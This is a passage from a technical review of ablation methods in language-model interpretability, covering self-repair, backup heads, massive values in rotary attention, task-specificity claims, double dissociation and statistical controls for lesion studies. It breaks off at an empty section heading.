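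A curve can also reveal a threshold. If removing 40 components does nothing and removing 50 destroys the model, the last ten may be special, or the network may have run out of spare capacity. Removing the components in a different order would help distinguish these explanations. A matching curve for randomly chosen components shows how many of them the network can lose before it fails.

Researchers can vary how much of each part they remove as well as how many parts they damage. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, zeroed 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the weights in individual matrices and scored the models' writing for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. In models with about a billion parameters, damaging one matrix in one layer was enough to produce symptoms. In a 7-billion-parameter model, even removing a whole matrix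 from one layer produced no detectable symptoms, but damaging several layers at once did. Zeroing a quarter of the weights in one type of MLP matrix across several layers left 41% of responses stuck in repetition. Testing only one layer at a time would have made each layer look unimportant.

### How a network makes up for a loss

Some of this resilience comes from self-repair, in which later components compensate for a removal. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Chinchilla. They gave the model 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as the sport an athlete plays, and replaced the output of one attention or MLP module at a time with its output on other prompts.

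For each module, they compared the direct and total effects on the logit of the model's preferred token. A logit is the score that the network converts into a probability. The direct effect is what the module itself adds to the logit, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much the logit changes once later layers have responded to the module's removal. In most layers, the total effect was often smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be larger because a removal can also disrupt later computations.

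Two responses explain this. In some cases, a later attention module contributed more, as when removing the attention module in layer 18 strengthened the one in layer 20. Some late MLPs also normally lower the logit of the leading token, and they lowered it less when the module supporting that token was gone. In the middle layers, where these effects were strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Removing a module that directly adds 2 to the logit would then lower the logit by only about 0.6. At layer 23, the size of the direct effect explained 92% of the variation in compensation between prompts.

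McGrath and colleagues warn against concluding that a component is unimportant because removing it does little. They add that more important components are more likely to withstand ablation, so the gap may be most misleading for the components a researcher wants to find. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, can't explain the self-repair they observed, because they trained their model without it.

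Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads in several model families on ordinary text. The repair was incomplete and very uneven. For the same head, later components might compensate for almost nothing at one token and overcompensate at another.

Some of the repair came from normalization. Removing a head usually makes the hidden state smaller, so normalization divides by a smaller number and enlarges what remains. Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, of which the head contributes 0.5. If normalization enlarges the remaining 14.5 by 2%, the logit becomes 14.79, a drop of 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this as a rough guide. In Ahmad and colleagues' true-or-false task, rescaling explained at most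 4.5% of the compensation they checked.

### Backups and counterweights

IOI has the clearest example of a backup. Three heads in GPT-2 small normally do much of the copying of the right name to the output. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

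Gong and colleagues also removed the three main heads while holding the backups' outputs at their values from the intact network. The preference fell by a further 0.57 logits. This is good evidence that the change in the backups' output causes part of the repair.

A backup head can be undetectable in the intact network. If head B outputs nothing while head A works but reproduces A's output when A is missing, removing B alone does no damage, just like removing a useless head. Removing A alone does no damage either, even though A produces the output in the intact network. Gong and colleagues therefore ranked heads by how much more damage their removal did once the main heads were gone. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this ranking scored 0.941 at identifying the known backups, compared with 0.665 for the best ranking based on the intact network.

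Ahmad and colleagues argue that compensating components don't switch on at all. In their account, a later component's contribution to the answer is

contribution = own + γ·λ

where λ is the dose given to the earlier component, and own and γ are fixed numbers. If γ is negative, the later component contributes more as the earlier signal weakens, and they call it a counterweight. Of 81 later components, 68 had a γ clearly different from zero, and it was negative for 52 of them. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at doses in between fairly well. On IOI, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule, all as counterweights. The rule holds only within the normal range of values, and the main evidence comes from one task with one-word answers.

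The difference affects how to interpret a small gap. Suppose a component adds 1 to a logit and a counterweight responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the component lowers the logit by 0.3, which correctly measures its net effect in the intact network. This misleads only someone who concludes that the component does nothing. If there is a dormant backup instead, the intact network may depend entirely on the component even though removing it does no visible damage.

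Ablation is still useful despite self-repair. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they stay near the top of a ranking by ablation effect even when the model partly compensates for their removal. Moderately important components are more likely to drop out of the ranking. Before concluding that a component does nothing, a researcher should at least remove it together with its likely substitutes.

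### More than one set can produce the effect

When several components can do the same job, the set that a study finds may be one of many. Eswar and colleagues zeroed rows of weights in four chat models to make them refuse harmful requests more often. They chose the rows with integrated gradients or with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that traces credit for an output backwards through the layers. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, zeroing the rows chosen by either method raised refusal of requests involving hate or crime to at least 82%, while the model refused at most 8% of harmless requests.

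Yet the two methods chose largely different rows. When each selected its top 1%, only 3% to 6% of the rows chosen by either method were chosen by both. The choice of rows still mattered. When Eswar and colleagues zeroed the rows chosen by relevance propagation, the model refused 81% of hate-related requests, compared with 27% when they zeroed random rows from the same layers.

Either set alone would have produced a large gap. Joshi and colleagues' warning against calling one such set *the* refusal mechanism applies here, and Eswar and colleagues explicitly don't make that claim. Their result also doesn't show that the model has two separate refusal mechanisms, because different rows can affect the same direction in the hidden state.

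Li and Subramani found a similar dependence on the selection method. They used two scoring methods to find the most influential heads and MLPs for six tasks in five models. For the same task, the two methods' sets overlapped by 0.23 on average, where 1 means identical. One method's sets for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. The selected components thus depended more on the scoring method than on the task.

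## Does damage to one task show that the components serve that task?

Researchers often name a set of components after the task whose score falls most when those components are removed. An ablation gap isn't enough to justify such a name, because almost any disturbance hurts some tasks more than others. A long calculation has more steps where an error can occur than a yes-or-no question, and guessing keeps a yes-or-no score near 50% however badly the model is damaged. Before crediting components with an ability, a researcher has to show that the scores fell by different amounts because the tasks need different abilities, not because they differ in length, format or difficulty.

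Two claims from 2025 show how hard it is to infer from damage to a task that the ablated components serve it. One is about understanding text and the other about understanding minds, but both trace the damage to the queries and keys in attention heads, and to the way most current models represent word order there.

### Rotary position encoding

To decide how much one token should attend to another, a head multiplies the query of the first by the key of the second, coordinate by coordinate, and adds up the products. Nothing in this sum depends on where the tokens stand in the text. Rotary position encoding, or RoPE, adds that information. It groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. For each further token, pair number j turns by

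θ_j = 10,000^(−2j/d)

where d is the number of coordinates in the head. If the query is at position m and the key at position n, the pair adds this amount to the match:

|q|·|k|·cos(φ + (m − n)·θ_j)

Here |q| and |k| are the lengths of the two arrows, and φ is the angle between them before they turn. Position matters only through the distance m − n.

In a head with 128 coordinates, the fastest-rotating pair completes a circle about every 6 tokens and the slowest about every 54,000, which is less than 7 degrees over a thousand tokens. The head can therefore use fast pairs to distinguish a neighboring token from one a few places further away, and slow pairs to match tokens by content almost regardless of distance.

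### Massive values and the understanding of context

In *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025) found that some coordinates of queries and keys are far larger than the rest. These coordinates lie mostly in the pairs that RoPE rotates slowly, at similar positions in different heads. The pattern appeared in every RoPE model they examined, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma, but not in GPT-2, OPT or Jamba, which don't use RoPE. It was also absent from the value vectors, which RoPE doesn't rotate.

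To define a massive value, they squared a coordinate's value at every token, added the squares and took the square root. A coordinate counts as massive if the result is more than five times the average for its head. (Massive activations, by contrast, are extreme hidden-state values at a few tokens.)

They then replaced the massive values with the average of the whole query or key array. They did this only while the model read the prompt, because doing it during the answer too would have damaged the model's ability to write at all. The table gives the results for Llama3-8B, in percent. The first four tasks are meant to need information from the prompt, and the other five facts stored in the weights.

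| Task | Guessing | Intact | Massive values overwritten | Other values overwritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | about 0 | 76.9 | 4.0 | 77.4 |
| AQUA-RAT (algebra, five options) | 20 | 53.5 | 9.7 | 53.9 |
| Finding a six-digit number in filler text | about 0 | 100 | 9.0 | 100 |
| IMDB (is a film review positive?) | 50 | 95.4 | 11.0 | 95.4 |
| Cities (is this city in this country?) | 50 | 99.4 | 88.2 | 99.4 |
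| Sports facts | 50 | 95.0 | 74.5 | 94.5 |
| Art facts | 50 | 93.5 | 64.0 | 93.0 |
| Technology facts | 50 | 92.5 | 74.9 | 92.5 |
| Celebrity facts | 50 | 95.0 | 73.0 | 95.5 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that massive values are critical for interpreting knowledge from the context, rather than for retrieving knowledge stored in the weights.

The contrast is smaller than it looks because all five fact tests are true-or-false or yes-or-no questions. If both answers are equally common, guessing would score 50%. Llama3-8B lost 23% of its above-chance accuracy on Cities, 46% on sports and 68% on art. Across the three models in the experiment, losses on the fact tests ranged from 23% to 68%, so fact retrieval also suffered a good deal.

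Answer length could account for much of the remaining difference. If each step of a solution had the same 23% risk of failing as a Cities question, only about 4% of 12-step solutions would get through every step without failing. GSM8K accuracy would then fall from 76.9% to about 3%, close to the measured 4.0%. Uniform damage could therefore produce a contrast of this size, although this arithmetic doesn't show that the damage was uniform.

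The IMDB scores suggest that the models failed to answer, just as the zeros on MMLU did for models without their keystone neurons. After their massive values were overwritten, Gemma2-9B scored 1.8%, Qwen2.5-7B 6.5% and Llama3-8B 11.0%, while guessing would give 50%. None of the outputs that Jin and colleagues print chooses a label. Gemma's output was a question about what kind of film the user was imagining. Llama's outputs seem to repeat the review, in one case along with the instruction that followed it.

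The damaged Qwen model offered to continue a story about Lena, who discusses Ingmar Bergman at a film festival in Stockholm. One of the paper's sample reviews is of a Swedish film about a student called Lena, and it mentions both Bergman and Stockholm. The model had evidently taken these details from its prompt but no longer did what the prompt asked. Under an accuracy score, this counts as a failure to understand context.

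The control doesn't rule out that the size of the change caused the damage. In one version, Jin and colleagues replaced between 1 and 20 of the smallest coordinates with the average, and accuracy barely changed. Suppose a head has one coordinate of 20 and twenty coordinates of 0.05, and the average is 0.1. Replacing the large coordinate with the average moves the vector by 19.9, while replacing all twenty small ones moves it by only about 0.2, about 90 times less.

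Jin and colleagues also tried other replacements, and GSM8K accuracy was 1.6% with zeros and 2.7% with the smallest value in the array, compared with 4.0% with the average. This agreement provides limited reassurance because their average covers the whole array. Ordinary mean ablation would replace each coordinate with its own average, and in LLaMA2-7B that method made massive activations harmless to remove. These results therefore don't show whether massive values vary in a way that carries information about the text or supply a large constant that the heads rely on.

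Another of their experiments supports their interpretation better. They told the models that geography had changed and New York was now in the United Kingdom, then asked whether it was still a city in the United States. Intact Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B gave the real-world answer only about half the time. They gave it clearly more often after the massive values were overwritten. General damage should lower a score, so the improvement is evidence that overwriting these values weakens the influence of the prompt more than it weakens stored knowledge. The improvement is not evidence that massive values hold the meaning of the prompt, because a model whose heads attend to the wrong tokens would also miss the false statement.

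### "Theory of mind" parameters

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what someone else believes or wants. In a standard test, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", and Sam reads the label without looking inside. A model should complete a sentence about what is in the bag with "popcorn", and a sentence about what Sam thinks is in it with "chocolate".

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, looked for the weights behind this ability. They scored each weight i by its Fisher information, which they estimated as the average squared slope of the loss over n stories:

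F_i = [g_i(x₁)² + … + g_i(xₙ)²] / n

Here g_i(x) is the rate at which the loss on story x changes with the weight. Suppose this slope is +3 on one story and −3 on another. Any small change to the weight would then lower the loss on one story and raise it on the other. The average slope is zero, as one expects after training, but the average squared slope, F_i, is 9. For a trained network, F_i approximates the curvature in the pruning formula from *Optimal Brain Damage*.

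Changing the highest-scoring weights lowered theory-of-mind scores, but it also made the models much worse at predicting ordinary text. So Wu and colleagues ranked the weights again on general web text and excluded every weight that came near the top of both lists. They set the remaining weights from the first list to the average of the other weights in the same matrix.

Changing at most 0.005% of the weights was enough to lower the scores, and in some models 0.0002% was enough. The paper's headline figure is 0.001%, or about 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion. Averaged over eight kinds of story, accuracy fell from 61.7% to 49.0% in Llama3-8B and from 66.9% to 43.4% in Qwen2.5-7B. Changing the same number of randomly chosen weights had almost no effect. The targeted weights are clearly not typical, but three features of the procedure weaken the evidence linking them to theory of mind.

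The subtraction removes only weights above the cutoff on both lists. If the cutoff is the top 300, a weight that ranks 250th on the stories and 350th on web text stays in the set, although it matters for both. Wu and colleagues also used the loss at every token to rank weights for web text, but only the loss at the last token for the stories. That token is usually a word that the model must find earlier in the story, so the remaining weights could be ones that help retrieve a word from the text, whether or not the question is about a belief.

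The reported effect is probably somewhat inflated, because Wu and colleagues tried 25 set sizes and reported the one that lowered theory-of-mind scores most. If random variation moved each score by about 2 points, the lowest of 25 would on average be about 4 points too low. An error of that size can't explain a drop of 23 points, but it matters for the smaller drops.

The test includes control stories that help check whether the damage affects theory of mind in particular. Two of the eight kinds of story involve a false belief. In the six control kinds, the character's belief is true, for instance because James watches his wife move his keys. Damage specific to theory of mind should lower the false-belief scores and leave the control scores mostly intact. The table gives the average changes for some of the models, in percentage points, calculated from Wu and colleagues' scores.

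| Model | False-belief stories | Control stories |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | −31.0 | −6.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | −37.5 | −10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −30.0 | −21.3 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | +2.3 | −12.9 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.0 | −22.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +19.3 | −6.6 |

The first two models show the expected pattern, and the last three show the reverse. In 9 of the 14 models with RoPE, scores fell more on the control stories than on the false-belief stories. Some of the small models' false-belief scores could not fall far because they started near 20%, but Llama3-8B-Instruct started at 87.5% and 68% on the two kinds of false-belief story. Averaging over all eight kinds of story hides these differences.

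Wu and colleagues tested the altered models on other tasks and found damage there too. Most of the models became worse at repeating a passage of up to 100 tokens, especially a long one. The measure was lenient, since it counted how many of the original tokens appeared in the output, in any order. Accuracy on MMLU also fell in most models. The drop was largest in subjects that Wu and colleagues consider close to theory of mind, such as business ethics, and smallest in subjects such as global facts and high-school mathematics.

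The paper attributes the damage to general machinery. In the query and key matrices, the selected weights cluster in the same RoPE pairs where the activations are largest. Changing these weights widened the average angle between a query and the first token's key from 66.5 to 69.2 degrees and slightly shortened the vectors, which lowered the match between them from about 21.8 to 17.7. The first token normally serves as an attention sink, and in layer 10 more than 30% of the sinks shifted. In one example, a head that had attended to words such as "the" and "of" began attending to commas. In Jamba, which has no RoPE, changing the selected weights did not lower the theory-of-mind score at any set size.

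Both papers tested Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and trace the damage to unusually large coordinates in rotary pairs. One calls their function contextual understanding and the other calls it theory of mind, largely because of the tests each chose. Nobody has shown that the two interventions affect exactly the same coordinates, but the resemblance is a good reason to doubt both names.

Wu and colleagues most often use the word "sensitive", which is accurate because theory-of-mind scores are sensitive to these weights but not to equally many random ones. The results don't support a claim that the weights represent beliefs or that the model uses them mainly for reasoning about minds. A useful further test would apply the same selection to stories without minds, such as stories about where objects end up, and check whether it finds the same weights.

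### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists face the same problem with brain damage. If a patient fails a difficult language test but passes an easy reasoning test, the injury may simply have made everything harder. They therefore look for a second patient whose injury impairs reasoning more than language. Together, the two cases form a double dissociation.

A simple model shows what the second patient adds. Suppose that the points lost on a task equal the severity of the injury times the fragility of the task, and that mathematics is four times as fragile as questions about cities. An injury that lowers the score on cities by 5 points then lowers the score on mathematics by 20. No injury, however severe, can lower the score on cities more than the score on mathematics. If researchers find one that does, severity and fragility alone cannot explain the results.

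Neither Jin and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues report a double dissociation. Overwriting massive values hurt every task in the table, especially those with long answers. Jin and colleagues would have a much stronger case if they had also found components whose removal hurt Cities more than GSM8K.

A double dissociation still doesn't identify what either set does. Suppose one set of heads helps a model read long prompts and another helps it write long answers. Removing the first set hurts questions about a long article more than mathematics, while removing the second hurts mathematics more. A researcher might call them comprehension heads and mathematics heads, and both names would be wrong. BERT's outlier dimensions 308 and 381 also showed a double dissociation between similarity and grammar, which may partly have reflected the layers where each dimension mattered.

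### Testing several tasks at once

With more than two tasks, researchers can compare the damage that a set does to its own task with the damage that other tasks' sets do to it. Li and Subramani did this for their six tasks, which include addition, Boolean logic, science questions and the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Their specificity gap for a task is

specificity gap = (damage from the task's own set) − (average damage from the other five tasks' sets)

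Averaged over tasks and models, the gaps for sets of attention heads and whole MLPs were only 0.7 and 5.4 percentage points under the two scoring methods. Yet on five of the six tasks, these sets clearly did more damage than random sets with the same number of heads and MLPs. The ordinary comparison with random components would therefore have supported giving five different task labels to sets that are largely interchangeable.

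One reason is that the sets share many components. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six sets under one of the scoring methods. Fourteen were MLPs and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the start of the text. When Li and Subramani removed only the components in one task's set that were not in another's, performance on the other tasks usually fell at least as much as performance on that task. Addition was the exception. Its exclusive components accounted for 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% of accuracy on the other tasks.

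Sets of individual MLP neurons were much more specific, with gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points, but the selected neurons varied widely between examples. Li and Subramani selected the top 10% of neurons for each example, then kept those selected in at least half of a task's examples. These recurring neurons made up only about 4% of the selection for a typical example, compared with 78% to 89% for heads and MLPs. So removing the recurring neurons for addition mainly hurts addition, but most of the neurons that matter for any particular sum aren't among them. In a smaller experiment on Gemma-2-2B, sparse autoencoder features behaved much like neurons.

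Han, Andreas and colleagues ran a larger comparison, with 46 tasks in six models, in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026). They sorted the tasks into language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, following the division of labor neuroscientists found in the human brain. Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical prompts with different answers, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". They scored each neuron by multiplying the difference in its activation between the two prompts by the slope of the model's preference for the right answer.

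One study took the top 0.1% of neurons for each task and replaced their values while the model worked on a different task. This avoids the circularity of testing neurons on the task used to select them. It is also a stricter comparison than one with random neurons, since every set contains neurons that strongly influence some task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they didn't.

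These numbers depend heavily on the replacement value. In their main experiment, Han and colleagues replaced each neuron's value with its value on the other prompt in the pair, which pushes the model towards the wrong answer. They also tried averages and zeros in one model, Qwen2.5-32B. Each cell in the table gives the percentage points of accuracy lost on other tasks in the same domain, then on tasks in other domains.

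| Domain of the neurons | Value on the paired prompt | Average | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

The first number is larger in every cell, and the pattern runs in both directions between domains, so this is a double dissociation on a large scale. The size of the effect is less certain. Replacing the neurons for a physical or social task with averages lowered performance on other tasks in the same domain by less than 2 points. The evidence is also weakest for social reasoning, the domain closest to theory of mind, where the difference between domains was not statistically significant across the six models combined (p = 0.074).

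How selective the damage is also depends on how many neurons are removed. In Qwen2.5-32B, removing the top 0.05% did 12.9 times as much damage within domains as across them. Removing the top 5% lowered the ratio to 2.6, although the difference grew from about 14 points to 26. Neurons further down the ranking affect other domains as well as the task's own.

Han and colleagues illustrate the dissociation with a question about a rubber band left in a hot car. Qwen2.5-32B gave correct physics in faulty grammar when they set its language neurons to zero, and wrong physics in grammatical sentences when they set its physical-reasoning neurons to zero. This is only one example, and it used the top 5% of neurons, the least selective set they tested.

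Tasks in the same domain also resemble each other in ways that have little to do with reasoning. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template with two worked examples, and most of the arithmetic tasks end in a number. Because Han and colleagues scored neurons at the last token before the answer, some "formal reasoning" neurons might simply make a number more likely as the next word.

They tested part of this objection. Grouping tasks by how similar their prompts were in wording or meaning reproduced the four domains less well than grouping them by shared neurons. After adjusting for prompt similarity, they still found more shared neurons among tasks in the same domain. GPT-2, which fails nearly all the reasoning tasks, showed no clear division between the three kinds of reasoning. These checks make vocabulary an unlikely explanation for the whole pattern, but they don't separate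 a kind of reasoning from the kind of answer it produces. That would take tasks that need the same reasoning but different kinds of answer.

### Damage that rises with a property of the text

Liu and colleagues tested whether damage grows with a text's narrativity, rather than comparing separate tasks. Narrativity is how strongly a text has characters, a sequence of events and an imaginable world, and people had rated it for 394 short texts. Using other texts, Liu and colleagues had selected components that were more active when narrativity was higher. They removed these components and measured how much worse the model became at predicting each of the 394 texts.

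When targeted sparse autoencoder features were ablated, the correlation between a text's narrativity rating and the added loss was 0.83 in GPT-2, 0.86 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.84 in Llama-3.1-8B. For the same number of random features, it was between 0.01 and 0.07. For attention heads, it was between −0.01 and 0.27. The result for features is better evidence than a single ablation gap, because general damage could explain it only if that damage increased with the ratings across hundreds of texts.

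The damage may still depend on something that accompanies narrative, rather than on narrative itself. Besides having characters and events, stories may differ from explanations in sentence length, tense and pronouns, and some of the selected features seem to respond to properties like these. For example, one Gemma feature's activity had a correlation of 0.86 with narrativity, but its automatic description is "punctuation and sentence endings".

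Liu and colleagues also tested tasks outside the original texts. In one, the model had to choose the right ending for an English story. Removing the features lowered accuracy by 9.1 points more than removing random features did in Gemma, and by 6.4 points more in Llama. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions without a story, removing the features did no more harm than removing random ones in either model. These results support a link between the features and stories, beyond the general damage that removing features can cause, though the two tests differ in format as well as subject.

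The evidence for the finer labels was weaker. Liu and colleagues divided the features into groups for agency (characters who act and feel), events and world-building, then removed one group at a time and asked the models to write stories. Other language models rated the stories from 1 to 5. In Llama, the agency and event groups had almost the same number of features.

| Features removed from Llama | Change in agency rating | Change in event rating |
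|---|---|---|
| 416 agency features | −2.38 | −2.02 |
| 414 event features | −0.99 | −1.59 |

Removing each group of features lowered that group's own rating more than it lowered the other rating, so the result has the form of a double dissociation. But removing the agency features damaged the sequence of events more than removing the event features did. Liu and colleagues therefore describe the match between groups and effects as partial. They also found no selective effect for world-building.

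### Donkey Kong transistors

Nobody knows in advance what each component of a language model does, so it is hard to tell how often a selective loss leads to a wrong label. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscience methods to a system that engineers understand completely, a simulated MOS 6502 processor. The Apple I used this chip, and the Atari game console used a nearly identical version. They disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether the processor could still start each of three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

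Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on the three games, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three. The remaining 385 transistors, or 11%, each stopped one or two games when disabled. Some were necessary for only one game, and by the logic of lesion studies, these would be "Donkey Kong transistors" or "Space Invaders transistors".

Jonas and Kording call that conclusion "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that any program can use. A transistor might be necessary only for Donkey Kong because, of the three games, only that one uses a certain instruction when it starts. Another game that used the same instruction would also fail without the transistor. The processor's designers finished it years before anyone wrote Donkey Kong, so they can't have included a transistor for that game.

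Disabling one transistor stops Donkey Kong and leaves Space Invaders running, while disabling another does the reverse. This dissociation involves no noise, no partial loss and no doubt about the replacement value, but neither transistor contains the rules of a game or any other mechanism specific to that game.

The processor experiment shows that damaging a general-purpose part can produce the same pattern of losses as damaging a specialized one, and that three games are too few to distinguish the two. It isn't evidence against specialized components in language models because, unlike a processor, a language model is trained on text that includes stories, sums and arguments, so some of its components could specialize in them.

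Jonas and Kording suggest that the lesions would have been more meaningful if they could have isolated a single function, for example by making the processor perform the same mathematical operation at every step. Each game combines many operations, and so does a theory-of-mind story, which requires a model to parse sentences, track objects, recall a word and produce it in the right place. If two stories differ only in whether a character saw the keys move, a component whose ablation affects performance on only one of them is much more likely to have something to do with belief.

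## Which controls make a gap informative?

If random components match the targeted ones only in number, the gap could arise because the targeted components are in fragile layers, have large values, are active more often, or looked important by chance in one sample of data. Huang tested some of these explanations for five attention heads in GPT-2 small, and also found that a mistake in the code or a poor performance measure can matter just as much.

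In the main task, GPT-2 read four random words and a period, then the first three words again, and had to predict the fourth. Huang zeroed each of the 144 heads in turn and recorded how far the log-probability of the correct word fell.

### Errors in the ablation itself

Huang compared the faulty code, which ablated a slice of the heads' mixed output, with a corrected version. Across the 144 heads, the damage under the two versions had a correlation of only 0.057, and the two lists of the five heads whose ablation did the most damage did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller version of GPT-2, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again did not overlap.

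A random baseline would not have exposed the mistake, because the code would have ablated random heads in the same faulty way. Huang instead ran automatic checks on a small model to test whether the intervention zeroed the requested head's values without changing the other heads' values, and whether switching it off restored the original output exactly.

### Floors and ceilings

Huang also tested GPT-2 on adding two numbers between 1 and 20, to see whether the heads that matter for copying matter for other tasks. The model answered 99.5% of the copying examples correctly and none of the additions. As in the tests of keystone neurons, accuracy that starts at 0% can't fall any further, so it can't show damage. Near 100%, accuracy falls only when another word becomes more likely than the right one. If the right word's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6, it is still the most likely word, so accuracy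 doesn't change, but its log-probability (in natural logarithms) falls by 0.41.

Log-probability avoids both problems, but it can fall even when the model had no apparent ability to lose. GPT-2 assigned the correct answer to an addition problem a typical probability of about 1 in 1,700, so it showed no ability to add. An ablation that lowers this probability further may only make the model less likely to output numbers.

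A better score can also be misleading. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) replaced the values of neurons in Llama-3.2-1B that they had linked to Hindi in its native script with averages from English text. Perplexity fell to 0.31 of its original value, but when they read the output, they found that the model had switched to fluent English rather than become better at Hindi.

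### Choosing on one half of the data and testing on the other

Choosing the heads whose ablation does the most damage, then reporting that damage on the same examples, exaggerates the effect. Even if no head mattered, random error would make some ablations look harmful, and the five highest of 144 damage estimates would average about two standard errors above zero. On new examples, the estimated damage from ablating those five heads would average about zero.

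Huang therefore split the 200 copying examples in half, chose the five heads whose ablation did the most damage on one half, and measured the damage from ablating them on the other. In GPT-2, three of the five heads were in the first layer, one was in the second and one was in the last.

| Heads removed | Damage in GPT-2 small | Damage in DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Five chosen heads | 0.412 | 0.586 |
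| Random heads | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Random heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.054 |

A fall of 0.412 lowers the correct word's probability by about a third. This figure is the average damage from removing the five heads one at a time, so it doesn't measure the effect of removing all five together.

The heads' ranking was almost the same in both halves (rank correlation 0.974), so luck played little part in this choice. Luck matters more when effects are small. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) edited the hidden state of Llama-3.2-1B and scored the effect on a scale where 1 is the effect of changing the prompt. The effect was 0.0018 on the data used to settle the design, with an interval that excluded zero, but −0.0006 on the test data, with an interval that included zero.

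Testing on held-out examples removes any advantage the targeted components gained by luck, but not the advantage they get from the selection rule. Huang chose heads because ablating them did damage, and the ranking was so stable that ablating them was almost certain to do more damage than ablating random heads on similar examples. When a score estimates damage, as the one for cultural neurons does, a gap on held-out data likewise confirms the score but adds little evidence about what the components compute.

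### What the p-values mean

Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, and none did as much damage as the chosen five. The p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1), where k is the number of random sets that did at least as much damage and B is the number drawn, so here it is about 0.001. Adding one to both numbers counts the targeted set as one of the draws. Without that, the p-value would be zero, which would imply that no random set could ever do as much damage. The comparison with heads from the same layers also gave 0.001.

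To test task specificity, Huang subtracted the damage on addition from the damage on copying. Removing the chosen heads also lowered the log-probability of the correct sums by 0.273, which left a difference of 0.139. The difference was at least as large for 77 of the random sets, so p = 78/1,001 ≈ 0.078.

Huang had committed in advance to one larger run, with 500 examples per task. The difference shrank to 0.056, and 273 random sets matched or exceeded it, so p = 274/1,001 ≈ 0.274. Random sampling of the sets can't explain this change, since with 1,000 draws it shifts a p-value of 0.078 by only about 0.01. The heads also had an advantage in this test because they were chosen for how much ablating them damaged copying, but they still didn't stand out from the random sets.

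In DistilGPT2, the difference was 0.492 (p = 0.001), so the chosen heads may be more specific in that model. But DistilGPT2 also answered none of the additions, so addition is a poor comparison task for both models.

The number of random sets matters even more when a study tests several hypotheses. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) compares the neurons for each of 16 concepts with 320 random sets. At the end of training, ablating the neurons for eight of the concepts did more damage than ablating any random set, so each of the eight has a p-value of 1/321, or about 0.003115. The paper uses the Holm correction, which guards against chance successes among many tests and here requires the smallest p-value to be at most 0.05/16, or 0.003125. So 320 random sets were barely enough, and with 300 no concept could have passed.

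The same paper warns against expressing a gap in standard deviations of the random damage. A few random sets contained neurons that the network relied on heavily, and the spread of the damage kept growing with more draws. Ten or twenty sets will often miss these rare cases, which makes the standard deviation too small and the gap look more extreme than it is.

### The same layers and modules

Drawing the random set from the same layers as the targeted components removes the explanation that those components merely sit in a fragile part of the network. In GPT-2, this raised the average random damage from 0.029 to 0.051. These two figures understate the effect of location, because Huang's first control could include the chosen heads themselves, which account for about half of its average. Without them, the average would be about 0.015, so heads in these layers did more than three times as much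 damage as other heads in general. Location still explains only a small part of 0.412.

A control can also match components by module, since components in the same layer can belong to different modules. Ji and colleagues report that removing random neurons matched by module did far less damage than removing keystone neurons. In one of Eftekharizadeh's preliminary tests on Qwen3-1.7B, the top 24 of 476 components accounted for 91% of an effect, 2.85 times as much as random components of the same kinds from the same layers. But that ratio fell to 1.28 when Eftekharizadeh scored the effect over the full sequence of tokens, and a single random component then reproduced 104% of the effect.

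A pattern that holds across layers can reverse within a single layer. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) scores attention heads in Gemma 4 31B by how much they copy text. Across a slice of 192 heads, higher scores were associated with the heads that mattered most. But among the 32 heads of layer 26, higher-scoring heads did less damage when ablated, with a correlation of 0.37. The score seems to identify important layers better than important heads.

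### The same size of change

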